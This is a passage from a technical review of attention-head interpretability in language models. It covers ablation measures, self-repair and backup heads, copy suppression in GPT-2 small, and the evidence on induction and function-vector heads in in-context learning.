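|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | 0.103 | 9.35 | −1.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 0.020 | 2.04 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 0.000 | 1.22 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | 0.000 | 3.33 | −0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | 0.000 | 0.18 | −0.17 |

The heads carry information about the answer in every model, since inserting their outputs makes that answer more likely even when the question asks for something else. But in three of the five models, replacing those outputs in the retrieval run does not measurably lower the answer's probability. Kadir and colleagues point out that some models give the answer a probability close to 1 (a log-probability of −0.0001), which makes a drop hard to detect.

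This explains only part of the result. At that level of certainty, lowering the answer's logit by 3 relative to all the others would reduce its log-probability by only about 0.002 nats, so a useful contribution could go unnoticed. But if the answer truly depended on these heads, its log-probability could fall much further. The results would also fit an OR arrangement, in which other heads carry the same information. A logit difference would measure how much of the model's margin the heads supply.

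If necessity is near zero for single heads, as it is for these groups, then selecting heads by the sum of necessity and sufficiency ranks them almost entirely by sufficiency. The selectivity filter is also lenient, because any positive value passes.

As a check, Kadir and colleagues ran a second search that removes heads cumulatively, choosing at each step the head whose removal causes the largest further loss. It found sets whose removal did as much damage but that shared only three to five heads with the original 20. Both searches locate heads that matter for the task, but neither identifies a unique set of heads that retrieves the address.

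## Allowing for components that compensate

The heads with near-zero necessity scores in the network-address experiment may still have contributed to the model's output. When an ablation has little effect, other components may have compensated for the loss.

Wang and colleagues encountered this compensation with the three name movers of GPT-2 small. They had used path patching, which froze all the other heads, to show that these three strongly affect the logit difference. When they removed all three and let the other heads respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Anyone who had run only this second experiment might have concluded that three of the circuit's most important heads were unimportant.

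### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The direct effect of removing a head is the change in the answer's logit when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when later components recompute their outputs. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect*, projecting a component's output onto the answer's unembedding vector gives the direct effect, provided the final normalisation stays fixed, and an ordinary ablation gives the total effect.

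Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word. Removing the head changes its direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Judged by the ablation alone, the head would appear to add only 0.2.

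The 0.3 is a net figure. Some later components may have contributed 0.6 more, while others that depended on the head's output contributed 0.3 less. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda regard as breakage later in the model rather than repair.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated their search and picked the eight heads that now had the largest direct influence on the logit difference. In the intact model, four of these backup name movers behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two favour "John", the wrong answer.

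Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups as a group were already contributing 0.57 directly before the removal, and their contribution rose to 1.68 after it. When the researchers removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response causes part of the compensation.

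Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so could teach it to work when parts are missing. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Dropout may still contribute in GPT-2, but compensation can occur without it.

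*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* gave a model 1,209 factual prompts to complete and replaced the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the model's preferred word. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the preferred word's logit, also lowered it less after the replacement. When a middle layer's output was replaced, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

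That figure is for whole attention layers, so it can't serve as a correction factor for single heads. At some depths, the compensation was also very predictable from the removed layer's direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

### Single heads on ordinary text

The regularity largely disappeared when Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. In models of several families and sizes, later components partly compensated for the loss of many late heads. But the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, even for one head, and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect hardly predicted how much the logit changed when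 the head's output was replaced.

Part of the repair involves no other head or MLP layer. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector (LayerNorm, or a similar operation in newer models). A head that helps to predict the right word usually writes in roughly the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller factor S′, which scales up everything that is left. If nothing else responds, the result is

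change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose that the head again has a direct effect of 0.5, the right word's logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. The formula gives 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This is almost the same as the loss of 0.2 in the earlier example, although no other component has changed its output. The same rescaling adds much less to a logit difference, because the difference is a smaller number. GPT-2 small's logit difference is 3.56, and 2% of that is only 0.07. This is another reason to prefer logit differences.

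Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting each token's figure to between 0 and 100%. They call this a directional result, not a precise one. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity, so the number is best read as "a substantial part".

Neurons in the MLP layers provide another part of the compensation. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and a few neurons often account for much of it. In Llama-7B, for one head near the end of the model, the most active of 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate differ between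 prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

Given this variety, Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has one clear explanation. They speculate that several heads can often do the same job and that the first to do it signals that the job is done, which would suppress the others until that head is removed. They also remark, without a systematic test, that self-repair doesn't seem to occur when induction heads, or the earlier heads that induction depends on, are removed.

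### Every replacement is a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, later components always respond to an earlier component in proportion to its signal, so an ablation changes how much signal they get rather than switching them on.

Their main task is to judge statements true or false. Each prompt has a partner that differs in one detail, which makes a true statement false or the reverse. Consider one neuron whose activation helps to tell the two apart. Let m be the midpoint of its activations on the two prompts, and D the partner's activation minus the clean one. Replacing the activation with any value v then amounts to a dose of

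λ = 2(m − v) / D

A dose of +1 gives the clean prompt's signal, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the partner's signal. Suppose the activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on its partner, so that m = 2.5 and D = −3. The table also gives the dose for runs on the partner prompt, where D = +3.

| Replacement value v | Dose on the clean prompt | Dose on the partner prompt |
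|---|---|---|
| 4 (clean activation) | +1 | −1 |
| 3 (an average over some dataset) | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2.5 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (partner's activation) | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −1.67 | +1.67 |

Zero ablation doesn't remove the signal here. It pushes towards the wrong answer on the clean prompt, harder than the partner's activation would, and makes the correct signal stronger than normal on the partner prompt. Replacing the activation with an average of 3 leaves a third of the signal in place on the clean prompt. With resampling, the dose depends on the other prompt. In a balanced set of true and false statements, it is close to +1 about half the time and close to −1 otherwise.

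The dose also depends on the pair of prompts. When D is small, even a reasonable average can produce a very large dose, and Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. A head's output is a vector, so the line runs between its outputs on the two prompts. A replacement that lies off this line also makes changes that the dose doesn't measure.

The second half of the account is a law for how a later unit responds:

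E = own + gain × λ

E is the unit's contribution to the right answer, measured by how far the answer's margin falls when the unit's activation is replaced with its value on the partner prompt. The gain is fixed. A unit with negative gain is a counterweight, which works against the earlier signal. For example, a unit with own = 0.1 and gain = −0.3 contributes −0.2 in the clean run. Under the mean ablation in the table, λ is 0.33 and the unit contributes 0. A researcher would see this rise of 0.2 and call it compensation, although the unit is following the same rule as before.

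Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict, then varied the dose of those neurons. This could reach 81 later directions, most of them single neurons. Of these, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 had a negative gain. Lines fitted to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range.

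In GPT-2 small, they varied two name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, and examined the ten heads of the published circuit in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative gains, and five of these were backup name movers. The gain largest in magnitude, by far, was −0.89, for head 10.7, a negative name mover. The backups' gains ranged from −0.02 to −0.13. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became a straight line when they varied head 10.7 together with the name movers.

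This is good evidence that many components respond before anyone ablates anything, but weaker evidence that the response follows an exact straight line. The count of 68 is evidence that a gain isn't zero, but it doesn't show that a line fits better than every gentle curve, and the extra doses lie between the fitted ones. The GPT-2 result also depends somewhat on how the line is fitted. Without the clean run in the fit, two of the seven heads fail the test, and one earlier head, which the intervention can't reach, passes it.

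### One cause or several

The dose account explains some findings that puzzled earlier researchers. If each prompt gets a different dose, the response will look noisy even when the gain is constant. The account also fits well with anti-erasure neurons, which subtract less when there is less to subtract, and with the nearly linear response at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model.

The law leaves a good deal uncovered. It holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Responses level off beyond that range, and zero ablation can land well outside it. The main task ends in a single word, true or false, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the later directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Ordinary text has no partner prompts, so nobody has shown that differences in dose produce the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw there. Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results don't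 rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

The law also does not replace the rescaling by LayerNorm. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they audited to this rescaling, but their main intervention inserts the partner's activation, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas an ablation usually does.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split the repair into three parts that add up exactly to the total. They zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL that attend to the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Other components restored 0.97 logits of the lost difference. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally lower the right name's logit and now lowered it less, 0.51 from all other heads and MLP layers, and 0.14 from normalisation. Only the first two parts could be counterweights in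 the dose account's sense.

Self-repair seems to have more than one cause, as the earlier view held, but the dose account probably explains a large part of it. Under either view, an ablation score understates the head's contribution. The disagreement does matter for claims about the model, because a fixed response to a signal is not evidence that the model contains a mechanism for repairing itself.

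The amount of repair also seems to depend on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at a point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the model restored about 0.55, so the ablation slightly improved the answer. In the largest, with 12 billion, it restored about 0.12. Individual heads in the largest model still responded to the ablation, since holding 34 of them at their clean outputs in a related test raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. These results cover one task and one trained model of each size, but they suggest that ablation results may be most misleading in small models, which researchers study most often.

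### Ablations that allow for compensation

The most direct way to allow for compensation is to remove heads in sets. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and their backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing them individually. The matched controls then have to be sets of the same size.

Choosing the set is harder, because a backup may show no effect until the heads it backs up are gone. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate u twice, with and without a set S of heads already known to matter:

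growth = effect of removing u after S is gone − effect of removing u alone

In the OR arrangement described earlier, B matters only once A is gone, so B has a high growth score. An irrelevant head scores zero. Starting from the name movers of GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that uses only the intact model. Starting from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was 40%, so the method depends on which heads are removed as well as on how much damage their removal does.

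Results elsewhere were much weaker. In twelve further tests on four kinds of heads, growth scores agreed with directly measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method gives a shortlist of possible backups, which researchers then have to test, for instance by holding them at their clean outputs during the ablation. That test also needs controls. Holding Gong and colleagues' top eight candidates fixed lowered the result by 0.90 logits, and holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread.

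Removing heads in sequence shows when the compensation runs out. In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues found that after ten heads had been removed, the heads that lower the right name's logit had almost stopped doing so, which left them little room to compensate for further removals. Researchers have to measure the remaining heads again after each removal, because their effects change. The order of removal also affects which heads appear important, so it is worth trying more than one order and reporting the loss for the whole set.

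Comparing several replacement values also helps. For the head H from the earlier example, these could be its average output, its output from a text that names another city, and the midpoint between its outputs on the two texts. With matched prompts, a researcher can calculate the dose for each value and check whether two ablations changed the signal by very different amounts. A later head whose contribution changes steadily with the dose was probably responding all along, while one whose contribution stays flat and then jumps may be a true backup. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or keeping the normalisation factor fixed.

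Finally, a report should give both the direct and the total effect of each head, since the two together narrow down the explanations.

| Direct effect | Total effect of removal | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The head writes towards the answer, and little makes up for its loss |
| Large | Small | Later components compensate, or normally cancel part of what the head writes |
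| Small | Large | The head works through later components, as the S-inhibition heads do |
| Small | Small | The head is idle on these prompts, or is a backup |

The last row is the strongest evidence these two measurements can give that a head is idle, but it is not conclusive. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. Researchers can tell them apart only by removing the heads that the backup might stand in for.

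## Judging claims about copying and induction

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small attends to the right name in the sentences about Mary and John and lowers its logit. Those sentences are too narrow a sample of text to show what the head mainly does. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the same head on ordinary web text and found that one function accounts for most of its effect. Few claims about a single head have better support, so this one is a useful standard for judging the much broader claims about induction heads.

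### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

Given "All's fair in love and", the early layers of GPT-2 small favour "love" as the next word because it has just occurred. The right word is "war". Head 10.7 corrects the mistake in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text.
2. The head attends to that earlier occurrence.
3. It writes a vector that lowers the token's logit.

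McDougall and colleagues first looked for this behaviour in web text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that removing the head harmed most, which account for half of the head's benefit. In 80% of the sample, the head attended strongly to a token that the model was already predicting and lowered that token's logit more than almost any other.

They then examined the weights. For the OV circuit, they calculated how every logit changes if the head attends to a single token x. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, x was among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. For the QK circuit, they built the query from a token's unembedding vector, which represents a model about to predict that token. In 95.72% of cases, the best-matching key came from the same token in the text.

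A further test by McDougall and colleagues counts against another explanation of the second result, that the head matches any two similar vectors. The head might do this because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. When McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with queries built from tokens the model had read, instead of tokens it was predicting, the match was much less reliable.

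Weights show what a head would do with simplified inputs. To find out how much of its actual behaviour the three steps explain, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything else. At each position, they kept what the head writes only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and calculated

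share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head removed)

where D measures how far the model's predicted probabilities move from the original ones (the KL divergence), averaged over web text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the head gives D = 0.010 and keeping only copy suppression gives D = 0.0023. The share explained is then 77%, close to the 76.9% that McDougall and colleagues measured. In the 1% of cases where the head mattered most, the figure was 88.1%.

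This ablation tests a description of what a head does, whereas an ordinary ablation shows that the head matters. If the description were wrong, the procedure would delete the important part of the head's output, and the share of the effect that remains would be low. Restricting what the head writes leaves 81.1% of the effect when applied alone, and restricting where it reads leaves 95.2%.

The figure covers only the head's direct path to the logits, although most of its effect on the loss takes that path. The account also doesn't predict when the head will act or how strongly. When McDougall and colleagues restricted the query to the directions of predicted tokens, they recovered less of the effect, so something else in the residual stream also guides the head's attention. Removing the head's direct effect turned the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This fits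 Wang and colleagues' speculation about why such heads exist, but the change in confidence may be a side effect.

Copy suppression also connects observations that had seemed separate. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the token that an induction head would promote, more than any other head in the model does. Researchers had therefore given one behaviour two names, "negative name mover" and "anti-induction head", after seeing it in different tasks. Copy suppression also explains part of self-repair, because head 10.7 has less to suppress once the name movers are removed. Head 10.7 and the other negative name mover together supplied 39% of the repair in the Mary and John task.

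### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues made a far more ambitious claim, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on:

in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The loss is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The researchers tracked this quantity through the training of 34 models. Most were small models of one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

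In every model with more than one layer, the measure rose abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form them, didn't show this rise.

The changes in the models' predictions were consistent with induction. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

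All of this is correlation, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. An induction head needs keys that carry information about the previous token, which normally takes a head in an earlier layer. They changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of two:

new k_j = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. With this change, a one-layer model can form the mechanism, and one-layer models did show the jump. In two-layer models, the jump came earlier than usual.

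They also zeroed heads one at a time, with all attention patterns held fixed. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually *increased* the measure of in-context learning. This can happen because a model can often predict a word either from general knowledge of the language or from the earlier text. If an ablation damages the model's use of general knowledge, the earlier text can improve its predictions more.

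Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the induction mechanism in two-layer models without MLP layers. As in the copy suppression test, he replaced a head's attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of the head's effect this preserved, compared with removing the head. For the head that looks one token back, attending only to the previous token preserved 99%. For the induction head, the textbook rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches preserved about 65%, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%. Even in this small model, the textbook rule leaves about a third of the induction head's effect unexplained, and the extended rule leaves about a quarter.

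### How Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence

The paper separately grades the evidence for two claims: that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, and that they contribute most of it. For small models without MLP layers, it rates the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLP layers, it rates the evidence as causal for both claims, but strong for the first and medium for the second. For large models, it rates the evidence for both claims as medium. That evidence is correlational and mechanistic for the first claim, and only correlational for the second.

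The evidence gets a lower grade for models with MLP layers because ablations are harder to interpret in them. Removing a head can disturb neurons that had adapted to its average output. Two heads may also feed the same neurons, which can work well enough with either one. The grade is lower still for large models because Olsson and colleagues had no full set of ablations for them. A full set would have meant rerunning 10,000 test texts for every head at every saved training checkpoint, and larger models have more heads and need more compute for each run.

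Their main worry is that the correlation may have a shared cause. During that window, a model may be learning something more general, such as how to combine heads in different layers. This would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that could produce much of the improvement. The two events would then coincide in every model even if induction heads accounted for only part of the improvement.

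The architecture experiment answers this objection for small models. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, yet it showed the jump once its keys included the previous token. Something close to induction therefore seems to be enough to produce the jump. But large models have many more heads that could form other mechanisms, and Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative explanation. They also had only 14 or 15 saved stages for each large model, so a match in timing is less striking.

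A steady gain of 0.4 nats doesn't show that the mechanism stays the same either. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training, so the same gain later in the text may become harder to achieve and require a new mechanism. The evidence that induction heads produce the gain is therefore stronger at the jump than at the end of training.

### Literal and abstract induction

Repeating exact tokens can't explain how a model learns a new task from its prompt. If induction explains most in-context learning, some heads must match things that are similar but not identical, and copy something closer to a meaning than to a token. Olsson and colleagues looked for such heads in their 13-billion-parameter model and described three that also pass the usual test on random tokens.

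| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score | Behaviour on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | Repeats names and phrases from earlier in the text |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | Attends to the word whose translation comes next |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | Attends to earlier lines of the same category |

Olsson and colleagues tested the third head on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to lines with the same pair of categories, even when the words differed.

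The translation head has a low copying score and doesn't always directly raise the logit of the right word. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. That would make sense if the head carries over a word's meaning and later components choose the language, but nobody has shown this for that head. Olsson and colleagues picked these three heads as examples and didn't report whether the model translates or classifies worse without them. They grade this evidence as "plausibility".

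Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested an intermediate case in which tokens match literally, but the right match depends on context. They built sequences from chunks that contain the same tokens in different orders, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". In the second chunk, "a" follows "c", but in the third, "b" does. A head that attends equally to every token that has followed "c" can't predict which one comes next.

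Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict such sequences from the prompt alone. Some of their induction heads, mostly in later layers, came to attend to the continuation from the right kind of chunk. Others, in earlier layers, attended to all continuations alike. When Saanum and colleagues zeroed all the induction heads, the two smaller models' accuracy fell to chance and the largest model's fell sharply. Zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. As described, this control matches the number of heads but not their layers, and zeroing is the harshest kind of ablation. Neither limitation is likely to reverse such a large difference.

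A second experiment gives better evidence about mechanism. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, head 13.4 attends one token back, like the earlier head in the standard induction mechanism. Without head 13.4, head 14.3 still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. If the two heads worked together as in the standard mechanism, head 14.3 should have lost its ability to find continuations at all. Head 13.4 therefore seems to pass on information about the wider context, and other heads presumably supply the previous token. This result concerns one pair of heads, but it shows that intervening on one head changes where another attends, which is the evidence required for the top rung of the ladder of claims.

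### Blocking only the induction pattern

Olsson and colleagues left open whether induction heads matter in large models that learn a task from examples. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova tested this on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix matching alone, and only about 3% of Llama's heads scored 0.3 or more. This result fits the idea of a few specialised heads much better than do the high averages that Bajaj and colleagues reported for other models.

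In one task, the prompt contains labelled examples of four-letter sequences. Sequences that alternate two letters, such as "X H X H", are labelled "Foo", and random ones are labelled "Bar". The model must then label a new sequence, and because the labels are arbitrary, it can learn the task only from the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with averages, and did the same to random heads. The random heads came from the same layers as these induction heads, so the comparison controls for layer. The earlier statement that they came from any layer except the last is wrong.

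They also left the heads in place and blocked only their induction pattern. In this task, a token could no longer attend to labels, line breaks or colons that followed an earlier token of its own kind. At the final colon, for example, a head could not read the "Foo" or "Bar" that came after earlier colons.

| Accuracy with ten examples (guessing gives 50%) | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
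| Unmodified model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Pattern blocked in the same 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Random 1% removed | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Pattern blocked in the same 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Random 3% removed | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Removing about ten of Llama's 1,024 attention heads eliminated most of what the model had learned from the examples. Blocking their attention pattern did nearly as much damage, which is evidence that the heads matter because of where they attend.

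In InternLM2, blocking the induction pattern in 3% of heads did more damage than removing those heads. Crosbie and Shutova interpret this as showing how much the heads depend on the pattern. Another possible explanation is that a head that can't attend to the labels must attend to something else and so writes misleading information, whereas removal replaces its output with a neutral average. The comparison also has no control for the effect of blocking itself. Blocking the same number of other positions in the same heads would show whether the loss is specific to the induction pattern.

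The effect varied with the task. With ten examples of word pairs such as "grape shark", removing 1% of the heads lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.4% to 96.2%, while removing 3% lowered it to 69.4%. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of Llama's heads cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a hate-speech task, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones. Crosbie and Shutova didn't try blocking the pattern on these tasks, and they say their experiments can't show whether other mechanisms also contribute.

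### Function-vector heads

Another kind of head, called a function-vector head, contributes to learning from examples. Todd and colleagues, and independently Hendel and colleagues, found that a vector taken from inside a model can represent a task such as "give the capitalised form". Adding this *function vector* to the model's activity makes the model perform the task without useful examples. The outputs of function-vector heads supply this vector.

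Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head, they gave the model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they inserted the head's average output from prompts with correct examples:

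function-vector score = p(right answer, with the inserted output) − p(right answer, without it)

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score hardly overlap with the top 2% by induction score. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high on the function-vector score.

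This correlation can mislead anyone who removes induction heads and sees accuracy fall. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the 1% to 20% of heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on few-shot tasks (tasks that the prompt explains with a few examples) fell further than when they removed random heads, and it fell further still when they removed function-vector heads instead. They then repeated the test but spared any head in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that weren't top induction heads still did serious damage.

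Yin and Steinhardt conclude that function-vector heads drive few-shot learning and that earlier studies credited induction heads with the effects of heads that are both types. They chose the heads using 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, so the result doesn't depend on reusing the same tasks.

The comparison somewhat favored the function-vector heads, however. The function-vector score measures how much a head helps on few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Heads selected for their effect on an outcome should affect that outcome more than heads selected for an attention pattern. Sparing the top function-vector heads also excludes from the induction group the heads already known to have a large effect on few-shot answers. The experiment shows that a high induction score is a poor guide to which heads matter for these tasks. It is weaker evidence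 that induction plays no part in them, because a head could use an induction pattern to gather the information in its function vector.

Training histories are consistent with such a connection. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first been strong induction heads, while no head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, and they propose testing this by removing induction heads during training.

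The difference in tasks also makes the results seem less opposed to those of Crosbie and Shutova. In the "Foo" and "Bar" task, the right label always occurs in the prompt, so a head can supply it by copying. Yin and Steinhardt drew on a collection that includes tasks such as capitalising a word, where the answer to a new question usually isn't in the examples. Copying can't provide that answer, but a representation of the task could help produce it. Both findings may be right for their own tasks, although the studies also used different models, and Crosbie and Shutova didn't set function-vector heads aside.

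### Two definitions of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the fall in loss along a text rather than by few-shot accuracy. They knew of both definitions and chose this one because it doesn't depend on a particular choice of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt tested their ablations on both measures, and when ablating one kind of head they again spared those with high scores for the other kind.

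Removing function-vector heads affected few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect on the fall in loss, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head did not affect the fall in loss much more than removing random heads did. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning can therefore be supported by one measure and contradicted by the other in the same model.

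Olsson and colleagues' data already suggested that the two measures differ. After the jump, their measure was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Large models are much better at learning tasks from examples, so the measure can't be tracking that ability. Larger models predicted better throughout the text, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the comparison between the 50th and 500th tokens leaves out.

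Loss can also fall for reasons other than learning a task. A character's name, the language of the text and a recurring phrase all make later tokens easier to predict. Repetition is common in ordinary text, and induction is well suited to it. Falling loss therefore supports claims about how models use earlier text in general, but claims about few-shot learning need evidence from few-shot tasks.

### Training a model to do more induction

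The experiments described so far remove induction heads from a trained model. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* instead tried to produce more of them during training. It trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on natural text, in some cases with short artificial snippets added. Each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in either the same or reverse order. Over the whole run, about a quarter of the training texts had a snippet before them. All models of the same size used the same amount of training computation.

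The snippets reliably increased induction activity but didn't consistently improve few-shot results. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best 1-billion-parameter model trained with snippets averaged 24.3%, and the one trained only on natural text averaged 24.2%. On tasks similar to those used for function vectors, the natural-text model was the best of its size. Benchmark scores around 24% may be too low to reveal a benefit, and larger models might respond differently.

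Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing matched random heads. The relative loss was greatest in the models trained only on natural text, although the models also trained on the snippets had more induction activity. The paper concludes that the extra activity was spread over redundant heads, none of which the model relied on much. This matters when judging a model from a scan, because more induction activity went with less dependence on any particular set of heads.

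It also gives a second reason, besides the correlation with function-vector heads, not to treat an induction score as a measure of importance. Even explicit training on backward copying, using reversed snippets, left backward-copying scores close to zero, so a model doesn't simply develop whatever copying pattern its training data contains.

The table sets the main claims about copying and induction against the best evidence for or against each.

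| Claim | Best evidence | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Head 10.7 mainly suppresses copying | An ablation that keeps only this function preserves 76.9% of the head's direct effect (McDougall and colleagues) | GPT-2 small; similar but less complete evidence in GPT-2 medium and Pythia |
| Induction heads produce most of the fall in loss along a text, in small models | Ablations and a changed architecture (Olsson and colleagues) | Models with up to six layers; weaker evidence for those with MLP layers |
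| The same holds in large models | Both appear at the same time in training (Olsson and colleagues) | Models with up to 13 billion parameters |
| Induction heads use context to choose between continuations | Zeroing induction heads; removing head 13.4 changes where head 14.3 reads (Saanum and colleagues) | Three Qwen2.5 models; the pair of heads in one of them |
| Induction heads matter for few-shot tasks with arbitrary labels | Removal with layer-matched controls, and blocking of the induction pattern (Crosbie and Shutova) | Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B |
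| Induction heads drive few-shot learning in general | Evidence against: little effect beyond random once function-vector heads are spared (Yin and Steinhardt) | Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with more than a billion parameters |
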